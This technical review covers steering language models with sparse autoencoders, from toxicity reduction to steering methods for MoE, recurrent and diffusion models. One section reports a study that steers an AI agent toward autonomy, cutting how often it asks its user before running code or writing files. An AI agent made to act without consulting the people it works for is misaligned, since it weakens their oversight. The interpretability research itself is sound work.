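One of the few tests to repeat a steering method on a larger model comes from Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*. Their method steers at several layers at once. It links a latent at one layer to a latent at the next layer that has an SAE if both are active on the same text and their decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.10. It then keeps the links that appear most specifically on text showing the target behaviour. If $F_l$ is the set of linked latents at layer $l$, the method adds their average direction:

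$$x_l \leftarrow x_l + \frac{\lambda}{|F_l|} \sum_{j \in F_l} d_{l,j}$$

Requiring similar directions is meant to prevent an edit at one layer from cancelling an edit at another.

Saadatinia and colleagues developed the method on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, then applied it to Qwen3.5-27B without changing the settings used to find the links. The model continued passages that tend to lead to toxic text, and a classifier estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic. The table shows how much steering reduced the average probability, so higher is better. The last column gives the perplexity of the continuations (how unpredictable the text is) relative to unsteered text.

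| Strength $\lambda$ | CircuitSteer | Mean difference, several layers | Mean difference, one layer | Relative perplexity with CircuitSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.212 | 0.241 | 0.122 | 1.01 |
| −2 | 0.344 | 0.301 | 0.162 | 0.97 |
| −3 | 0.419 | 0.383 | 0.197 | 0.95 |
| −4 | 0.451 | 0.417 | 0.209 | 0.90 |

Stronger steering reduced toxicity more, without the sharp change in perplexity that usually accompanies incoherent text. CircuitSteer did better than the mean-difference vectors at three of the four strengths, but its lead over the multi-layer version was small. Most of its advantage over the single-layer vector seems to come from steering at more than one layer.

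The reductions look much larger than the best ones on the same task in the smaller models, which were 0.113 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.128 for Llama 3.1 8B. They don't show that larger models are easier to steer, because the figures depend heavily on the test. The results for Gemma 2 2B at a strength of −3 were 0.051, 0.075 and 0.229 in three different tests. The Qwen model also belongs to a different family and used TopK SAEs from the Qwen-Scope collection, while the Gemma SAEs were JumpReLU. Saadatinia and colleagues give no reconstruction error for the Qwen SAEs and tested only toxicity at this size. They checked general knowledge only in the two smaller models, where strong steering lowered MMLU accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

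The evidence from Gemma 3 12B is weaker. Liu and colleagues tested NIFS, their method of adding neighbouring latents to a steering vector, with the same four scoring rules and three tasks. It raised the success rate in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.16 to 2.75 percentage points, and lowered it by 0.17 points in the other. The average gain was 0.95 points, compared with 1.05 in Gemma 2 2B and 1.83 in Llama 2 7B, so there is no clear trend with size. Many of the gains at 12B are small enough to be chance, and Liu and colleagues give no margins of error for that model.

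After steering with NIFS, 71% to 75% of Gemma 3 12B's outputs on the toxicity task were acceptable, almost the same range as for Gemma 2 2B, so steering didn't collapse in the larger model. It is hard to say how much steering helped, because there is no unsteered result for comparison.

### SAEs for models with 70 billion parameters or more

Saadatinia and colleagues did not test larger models because public collections of SAEs covering several layers were only available for models with up to 27 billion parameters. The public SAEs described here for models above that size come from Goodfire and cover individual layers.

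In 2024, Goodfire trained an SAE on chat data for Llama 3.3 70B. The SAE reads layer 50 and has an L0 of 121, according to Goodfire's description of the release. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes steering the model towards talking like a pirate and asking it about the Andromeda Galaxy. Pirate expressions began to appear at a steering strength of 0.4, and the style changed completely at about 0.5. Most of the facts were still correct at 0.6, but many were wrong at 1, with some quantities converted into nautical units. At 1.4, every factual claim was wrong, but the language model grading the replies still gave a high score because it assessed only coherence and pirate speech.

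In the same article, Goodfire says that SAEs narrower and sparser than usual work better for steering. Such SAEs would normally have a higher reconstruction error, so the claim is consistent with the finding that, in smaller models, lower error didn't go with better steering. But Goodfire gives no measurements to support it and doesn't report the reconstruction error of its own SAE.

DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, is a *reasoning model*, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering. Goodfire trained two SAEs on it in 2025, one using general reasoning and one using mathematics. According to Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, steering failed when it began at the first token of the chain of thought, and worked only after the model had written an opening phrase restating the user's question. More than 95% of the model's English chains of thought begin with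 "Okay", and Goodfire suspects that the model processes this standard opening as part of the prompt. A user who steered from the start could wrongly conclude that a latent has no effect.

Some latents in DeepSeek-R1 also responded unusually to steering strength. When Goodfire increased the strength beyond the useful range, the model went back to its normal behaviour, and its output became incoherent only at still higher strengths. These are selected examples, and Goodfire had not measured how common the pattern is.

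Goodfire shows that steering can alter Kimi K2 Thinking's chain of thought while the model is writing it, but gives no scores for steering or reconstruction. The table also includes two projects in which OpenAI and Anthropic trained SAEs on their own models. Neither company has published the size of its model.

| Language model | Evidence on reconstruction | Evidence on steering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Error, loss and equivalent training compute | Effects of removing latents only |
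| Claude 3 Sonnet | At least 65% of variance explained | Examples, including the Golden Gate Bridge |
| Llama 3.3 70B | L0, but no error | Examples and a separate experiment |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | Examples |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | None | Demonstration |

In this table, only the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs have both a published reconstruction measure and published steering results. Those steering results are mostly individual examples, so they can't show whether reconstruction error affected steering. OpenAI later tested steering on GPT-4o more systematically, with 1,000 latents, but studied only one SAE, so it could not compare SAEs of different quality.

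### Can a larger model recover from steering?

In the separate experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, the model sometimes returned to the user's question while it was still being steered. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain how to do things such as calculate a probability. They steered each model with latents unrelated to the question, at strengths chosen so that first attempts at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

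In one case, steering Llama 3.3 70B with a latent for body positions made it answer a question about probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. The model then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. Its second answer scored 75, although it still mentioned an irrelevant law of optics. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its 4,877 steered replies and improved its answer in 3.8%. The other four models, which had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, did so in fewer than 1%. None of the 7,892 replies without steering included a restart.

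The restarts are unlikely to depend on reconstruction error. McKenzie and colleagues added the SAE's decoder directions at layer 33, where they produced better results, although the SAE was trained to reconstruct activations from layer 50. Vectors made without an SAE, from differences between Wikipedia texts, also led to successful restarts in 3.6% of replies.

Much of the effect may be a response to the text already written. When an unsteered Llama 3.3 70B had to continue an answer that began off topic, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time. In a second test, however, on-topic text explained only about half of the improvement after a restart. Setting 26 latents associated with self-correction to zero reduced restarts by a quarter.

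This kind of recovery could also weaken useful steering, especially in long replies. Instructing the model to get back on track after going off topic raised the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 14.8%, so a prompt's wording can work against a steering vector. The experiment used only deliberately irrelevant steering, so the risk may be smaller for a persona that still answers the question.

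It is also unclear whether size is the cause. Gemma 2 27B is much larger than Llama 3.1 8B, but both rarely recovered. Llama 3.3 70B differs from the other models in training, and from the Gemma models in architecture as well. McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of size.

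## What changes when the architecture is different?

Researchers can train SAEs on mixture-of-experts, recurrent and diffusion language models in much the same way as on standard transformers, because these models also have a residual stream, but each model needs its own dictionary. Steering works in several of these models, but most of the studies don't report reconstruction error, and those that do rarely change only the architecture.

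### Where an SAE attaches

A *mixture-of-experts* (MoE) model replaces each MLP layer of a standard transformer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The experts add their output to the residual stream as a single MLP would, so an SAE can attach in the same place. The router reads from the residual stream, so a steering vector added there could change which experts process a token.

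*Linear-recurrent* models, including state-space models such as Mamba, replace attention with a fixed-size memory, called the state, which they update at each token. *Hybrid* models combine recurrent and attention layers. An SAE on the residual stream can represent what a recurrent layer adds for the current token, but not the memory the layer keeps for later tokens.

Diffusion language models start with masked positions and fill them in over many steps, using the text on both sides. Each position has a new activation at every step, so researchers have to decide whether to train the SAE on masked or visible positions, and at which steps to steer.

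The largest of these collections is *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen Team at Alibaba. It contains 14 sets of TopK SAEs for seven models, with a separate SAE for the residual stream at every layer.

| Model | Type | Activation size | Width and L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Dense | 2,048 | 32k with L0 of 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 4,096 | 64k with L0 of 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Dense | 2,048 | 32k with L0 of 50 or 100 |
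| Qwen3.5-9B | Dense | 4,096 | 64k with L0 of 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Dense | 5,120 | 80k with L0 of 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | 2,048 | 32k with L0 of 50, 128k with L0 of 100 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MoE | 2,048 | 32k with L0 of 50, 128k with L0 of 100 |

"Dense" here means only that the model has no experts. The Qwen3.5 models are also hybrids, as Young (2026) explains in *WriteSAE*, so the toxicity results for Qwen3.5-27B in the previous section come from a hybrid.

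Four of the models have activations with the same number of dimensions, so an SAE trained on one could be run on activations from another. The reconstruction would still be useless, because each model has learned its own directions in that space. A base model and its chat version are an exception, because the chat version is trained from the base model.

The Qwen Team trained the Qwen-Scope SAEs on text from its own pretraining data. Its description of the training gives no token count or reconstruction error, so it doesn't show whether MoE models are harder to reconstruct than dense ones. The team also left out activations with extreme norms, which were most common on the first token in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. When Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 SAEs without such tokens, inserting the reconstructions raised the model's loss sharply. The first token is therefore worth checking separately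 when inserting Qwen-Scope reconstructions into a model.

The two steering examples use Qwen3 models. In one, a model switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. The team ranked the latents by their activity on the faulty reply and found one for Chinese text. Suppressing it removed the Chinese. In the other, amplifying a latent for classical Chinese made a model continue a modern story in a literary style. Both examples are single cases, with no success rates given.

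### Steering an agent in a hybrid MoE model

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) reports a more systematic test. The model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. Each layer sends each token to eight of its 256 experts, plus a shared expert that every token uses. The 40 layers form ten blocks, each with three recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer.

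Yap trained nine TopK SAEs at four depths, each SAE on 200 million tokens of conversations and tool-use examples. The SAEs have 8,192 or 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64 to 128. Yap doesn't report their reconstruction error.

The aim was to steer five traits of an AI agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, attitude to risk and deference. Yap wrote 1,520 pairs of prompts meant to bring out more or less of a trait. For each trait, Yap fitted a *linear probe*, a formula that predicts from the latent values which kind of prompt the model has read:

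$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_j w_j z_j$$

The same weights then define a steering vector in the residual stream:

$$v = \sum_j w_j d_j$$

Projecting the probe through the decoder, as Yap calls it, adds the decoder directions of latents that predict more of the trait and subtracts those of latents that predict less. The resulting vector can therefore have negative coefficients, which an SAE's own encoding lacks.

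Adding $v$ to the original activation also avoids TopK's cutoff. Suppose an SAE keeps two latents per token, and the three highest scores are 5, 3 and 1. Raising the third score to 2.9 changes nothing, because TopK still discards that latent. Raising it to 3.1 makes TopK keep the latent at a value of 3.1 and discard the one that scored 3. By contrast, the effect of adding $\alpha v$ to the activation grows smoothly with $\alpha$, at least at that layer. Any method that adds decoder directions to the original activation has this advantage.

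Yap tested the vectors in 50 scenarios, with one unsteered condition and 35 steered ones, for 1,800 runs. The model could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were requests to the user. The table shows the best condition for each trait. Effects are in Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group.

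| Vector | Probe $R^2$ | Effect on asking the user | Effect on other tool calls | Scenarios with no tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 38% |
| Autonomy | 0.87 | −0.87 | +1.04 | 36% |
| Tool use | 0.79 | −0.60 | +0.39 | 26% |
| Deference | 0.74 | −0.58 | +0.80 | 46% |
| Persistence | 0.56 | −0.45 | +0.28 | 40% |
| Risk | 0.80 | −0.51 | 0.00 | 70% |

Autonomy gave the clearest result. At a steering strength of 2, requests to the user fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario, and other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10. Yap reports an effect size of $d$ = 1.01 for this increase, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.60 to 1.43. At a strength of 5, the model made no tool calls in any scenario.

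Steering strength had a less regular effect on tool use. At strength 2, 58% of scenarios had no tool calls, compared with 38% without steering. At strength 3, the model averaged 4.26 calls per scenario, and 88% of them were web searches.

### One trait or five?

All five vectors made the model ask the user less, and Yap concludes that they mainly act on a single "agency axis", which runs from deferring to the user to acting independently. The measures make this conclusion less certain. Yap counted a run as autonomous if the model never asked the user and as deferential if it did, so one measure is the reverse of the other. A run with no tool calls also counted as autonomous.

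The persistence and risk vectors had the largest effects on the autonomy measure (both 1.29 at a strength of 2), but they didn't clearly increase other tool calls. Models steered with these two vectors may have been doing less rather than acting more independently. The other three vectors reduced questions and increased other actions, which is better evidence of a shared disposition.

The deference vector is also hard to interpret, because adding it made the model less deferential by Yap's measure. Yap's definition of deference includes following instructions literally and not challenging the user. An agent that behaves this way might do the task without asking anything, so the vector may have worked as intended even though measured deference fell.

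The risk and tool-use vectors came from the same SAE at layer 21, and their probes predicted the prompts almost equally well ($R^2$ of 0.795 and 0.792). The two vectors were nearly at right angles to each other. Adding the tool-use vector produced more actions, while adding the risk vector only suppressed questions.

Yap concludes that the risk direction correlates with risky or cautious behaviour but doesn't cause it. This fits the earlier finding that latents that detect a trait often don't produce it. The probe may also have learned the wording of the prompts, since Yap generated many of them from templates. Yap measured risk by the share of tool calls that ran code or wrote files, and so would have missed any change in caution that didn't affect that share.

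Yap did not compare the SAE-derived vectors with ordinary mean-difference vectors made from the same prompts, so the study shows that SAE directions can steer a hybrid MoE model, but not that the SAE improved the steering. The study used one model and 50 scenarios per condition, so it could detect large effects much more reliably than moderate ones.

### Does a recurrent model decide while reading the prompt?

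Yap also tried steering autonomy only while the model generated its reply, which had no detectable effect at strengths of 1 or 2. At a strength of 2, steering only while the model processed the prompt raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 1.16 per scenario, and steering throughout raised them to 2.10. Yap argues that the model's behavior is determined during prompt processing and that its recurrent layers carry the result forward.

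This may not be specific to recurrent layers. Attention layers also give later tokens access to what the model computed from the prompt. In Gemma 3 4B, a standard transformer, Danilov and colleagues could change the persona in longer conversations only if they steered at least part of a later user message. Yap ran no comparison with a standard transformer and tested generation-only steering on just one trait.

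### State-space models

Two studies compared SAE latents in Mamba with those in Pythia, a family of standard transformers. *Towards Universality* (2024) found that the activity of many latents was correlated across the two kinds of model. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) examined which tokens each latent was active on, using 10 million tokens of Wikipedia.

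For every latent in Mamba-130m, they found the latent in Pythia-70m with the highest *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of tokens on which both latents were active divided by the number on which at least one was. They report that 99.98% of the Mamba latents aligned strongly with a Pythia latent.

That figure depends on their threshold. They counted any similarity above 0.35 as strong, and the highest they found was 0.41. If two latents are active equally often, a similarity of 0.41 means that each is active on only about 58% of the tokens where the other is active. Latents that are active often enough could also reach such scores by chance. Two unrelated latents that are each active on 57% of tokens would have a similarity of about 0.40. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline from random pairs, so the result is weak evidence that the models share features.

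They also suggest that Mamba's limited memory makes it combine unrelated formatting details. One Pythia latent responded only to line breaks after times in tables, while its closest match in Mamba also responded to slashes in web addresses, hyphens and some capital letters. But the Pythia SAE had 32,768 latents and the Mamba SAE had only 12,288, and an SAE with fewer latents is more likely to mix features whatever the model's architecture.

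These comparisons used the residual stream, so they did not test the recurrent memory itself. In Gated DeltaNet, the memory is a matrix $S_t$ that changes at each token:

$$S_t = g_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

The last term writes new information, contained in the vector $v_t$, at the address $k_t$, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the layer writes it. The first term fades old memory by a factor $g_t$ and partly clears whatever was stored at that address. For example, if the memory is empty, $\beta_t$ is 1, $k_t$ is $(1, 0)$ and $v_t$ is $(2, 3)$, the layer writes a matrix with rows $(2, 3)$ and $(0, 0)$. A later token that looks up $(1, 0)$ gets $(2, 3)$, and one that looks up $(0, 1)$ gets $(0, 0)$.

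A decoder direction from an ordinary SAE is a vector, so it can't replace a matrix that the model writes. Young trained SAEs in which each latent adds a matrix of the same form as the model's writes. Each of these matrices takes 256 numbers to specify, compared with 16,384 for an unrestricted matrix. To test the SAEs, Young replaced one of the model's writes with the most active latent and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed.

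Inserting the latent changed the output less than deleting the write did in 92.4% of 4,851 cases in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 88.1% of 2,500 cases in Mamba-2-370M. The replacements were still far from exact. In Mamba-2, the median KL divergence was 0.97 with the latent inserted and 1.62 with the write deleted. In RWKV-7, another recurrent model, inserting the latent changed the output less than deletion did in only 45% of cases.

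Lower reconstruction error may not ensure better replacements. An SAE for Qwen3.5-4B had about a quarter of the squared error of an SAE for the 0.8B model, but using its latents as replacements beat deletion in only 48% of cases. Young concludes that an SAE can reconstruct the memory accurately even if its latents don't point in the same directions as the model's writes. However, the two squared errors are hard to compare because they weren't normalized by the variance of each model's memory and the layers differed.

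Editing the memory can steer the model. At another layer of Qwen3.5-4B, Young amplified latents that were especially active at the ends of sentences, and the number of line breaks fell from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens. Doubling the strength brought it back up to 13.4. Someone relying on the latents' label might have expected more line breaks, not fewer. A similar attempt to change the number of capitalised words had no effect, and a different kind of memory edit that worked in Qwen3.5-0.8B failed in Mamba-2.

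### Reconstruction in diffusion models

*DLM-Scope* provides the closest comparison of reconstruction across architectures. It compares two diffusion models, Dream 7B and LLaDA 8B, with two models that generate one token at a time, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. Every SAE had about 16,000 latents and was trained on 150 million tokens from the same dataset. For the diffusion models, the researchers trained one set of SAEs on masked positions and another on unmasked ones.

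Allowing more active latents improved reconstruction in the diffusion models, as it does in standard transformers. LLaDA's deeper layers generally needed more active latents than its early layers to reach the same accuracy.

The main difference was that inserting an SAE with few active latents into an early layer could lower a diffusion model's loss, while the effect in the paired models was weak or absent. But *ScopeSAE* found lower loss after insertion in every Llama and Qwen model it tested, so a drop in loss doesn't reliably indicate a diffusion model. The losses also measure different tasks, because a diffusion model predicts masked tokens from incomplete text, whereas the other models predict the next token from complete earlier text.

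*DLM-Scope* also compared steering with one latent at a time. The table shows its results for Qwen2.5-7B and for Dream with SAEs trained on masked positions. The first score measures how much steering increased the concept's presence. The overall score also accounts for changes in fluency.

| Layer | Concept, Qwen2.5 | Concept, Dream | Overall, Qwen2.5 | Overall, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
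| 5 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 27 | 0.03 | 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.29 |

Up to layer 14, steering expressed the concept no more strongly in Dream than in Qwen2.5. Dream's advantage came in the deep layers, especially layer 27. The researchers steered Dream at every position in each of 30 steps, so steering had many more chances to affect its output than in Qwen2.5, which processes each token once. This repetition could explain the advantage even if Dream's latents are no better.

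### When to steer a diffusion model

Steering at every step can waste effort and damage the text if the model settles a property early. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) tracked latents for topic, sentiment and style in Dream, LLaDA and the 124-million-parameter models MDLM and SEDD. In MDLM, the topic latents reached half their total growth after 2% of the steps, while the sentiment latents took 23%. In Dream, all the growth came in the last quarter of the process.

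The argument for timing the steering is a budget calculation. Let $\alpha_t$ be the strength at step $t$, $s_t$ the effect of a small push there and $c_t$ its cost to quality:

$$\text{effect} = \sum_t \alpha_t s_t, \qquad \text{cost} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t c_t \alpha_t^2$$

For a fixed cost, the best schedule makes $\alpha_t$ proportional to $s_t / c_t$. If four steps have equal costs and $s_t$ is 3, 1, 0 and 0, steering in proportion to $s_t$ gives 58% more effect than steering equally at every step for the same cost. If $s_t$ were the same at every step, timing would make no difference.

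Nobody can observe $s_t$ and $c_t$ directly, so Zhou and colleagues used the growth of the relevant latents as a guide. If 60%, 30% and 10% of that growth occurs in three successive periods, the method steers at full strength in the first, half in the second and a sixth in the third. It changes the chosen latents and adds the reconstruction error back.

The table shows results averaged over the three properties. The first figure in each cell is a classifier's confidence that the text has the intended property. The second is a language model's grade for the text's fluency, from 1 to 5.

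| Model | Unsteered | SAE, every step | SAE, timed | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34% / 2.3 | 90% / 2.1 | 89% / 2.2 | 70% / 1.3 |
| SEDD | 33% / 2.2 | 98% / 2.0 | 89% / 2.2 | 97% / 2.1 |
| LLaDA | 35% / 3.6 | 95% / 2.6 | 85% / 3.0 | 53% / 3.4 |
| Dream | 31% / 3.8 | 100% / 2.1 | 99% / 2.2 | 96% / 3.0 |

Timed steering produced more fluent text than steering at every step in all four models, but in SEDD and LLaDA it also expressed the intended property less strongly. When the schedules were compared at equal confidence, which is a fairer test, timed steering gave better quality 82% of the time. Fluency still suffers in Dream, where the mean-difference vector was nearly as effective and produced much more fluent text. When Zhou and colleagues steered two or three properties together in Dream, timed steering lowered fluency from 3.8 to 1.3, below the 1.7 for steering at every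 step.

### Architecture or training?

MDLM and SEDD have the same architecture and were trained on the same text, but with different losses. Zhou and colleagues steered each model toward positive and then negative sentiment, and measured the difference in the share of positive texts. In MDLM, the difference was 74 percentage points when they steered layers 5 to 7, and smaller at later layers. In SEDD, it was 39 points at layers 5 to 7 and 91 at layers 8 to 10. The best layers to steer can therefore differ between models with the same architecture, but we can't tell from one pair of models how much of this came from the loss and how much from chance differences in training.

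Dream is a Qwen2.5 model further trained to fill in masked text, so the two models have nearly the same layers. Their different responses to steering probably come from Dream's new training task, its use of text on both sides of a mask, and its generation of text over repeated steps, rather than from a different kind of layer.

Yap's SAEs nearly allow a fair comparison between recurrent and attention layers. At each depth, one SAE follows a recurrent layer and another follows the next attention layer, with the same width and L0. Publishing their reconstruction errors would show whether accuracy differs between the two positions, but not whether the layer type causes the difference, because the residual stream after an attention layer also contains what the earlier recurrent layers added.

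*Qwen-Scope* includes SAEs that could be used to test whether reconstruction error differs between MoE and dense models. The MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B and the dense model Qwen3-1.7B have activations of the same size, and each has SAEs with about 32,000 latents and an L0 of 50. Someone could compare the errors of these SAEs on the same text, at the same relative depth. The wider SAEs for the MoE model would be less suitable because they have four times as many latents and twice the L0, and either change could lower the error. Even with the matched SAEs, model size could affect the result, since the MoE model has far more parameters and larger models seem to need wider dictionaries.
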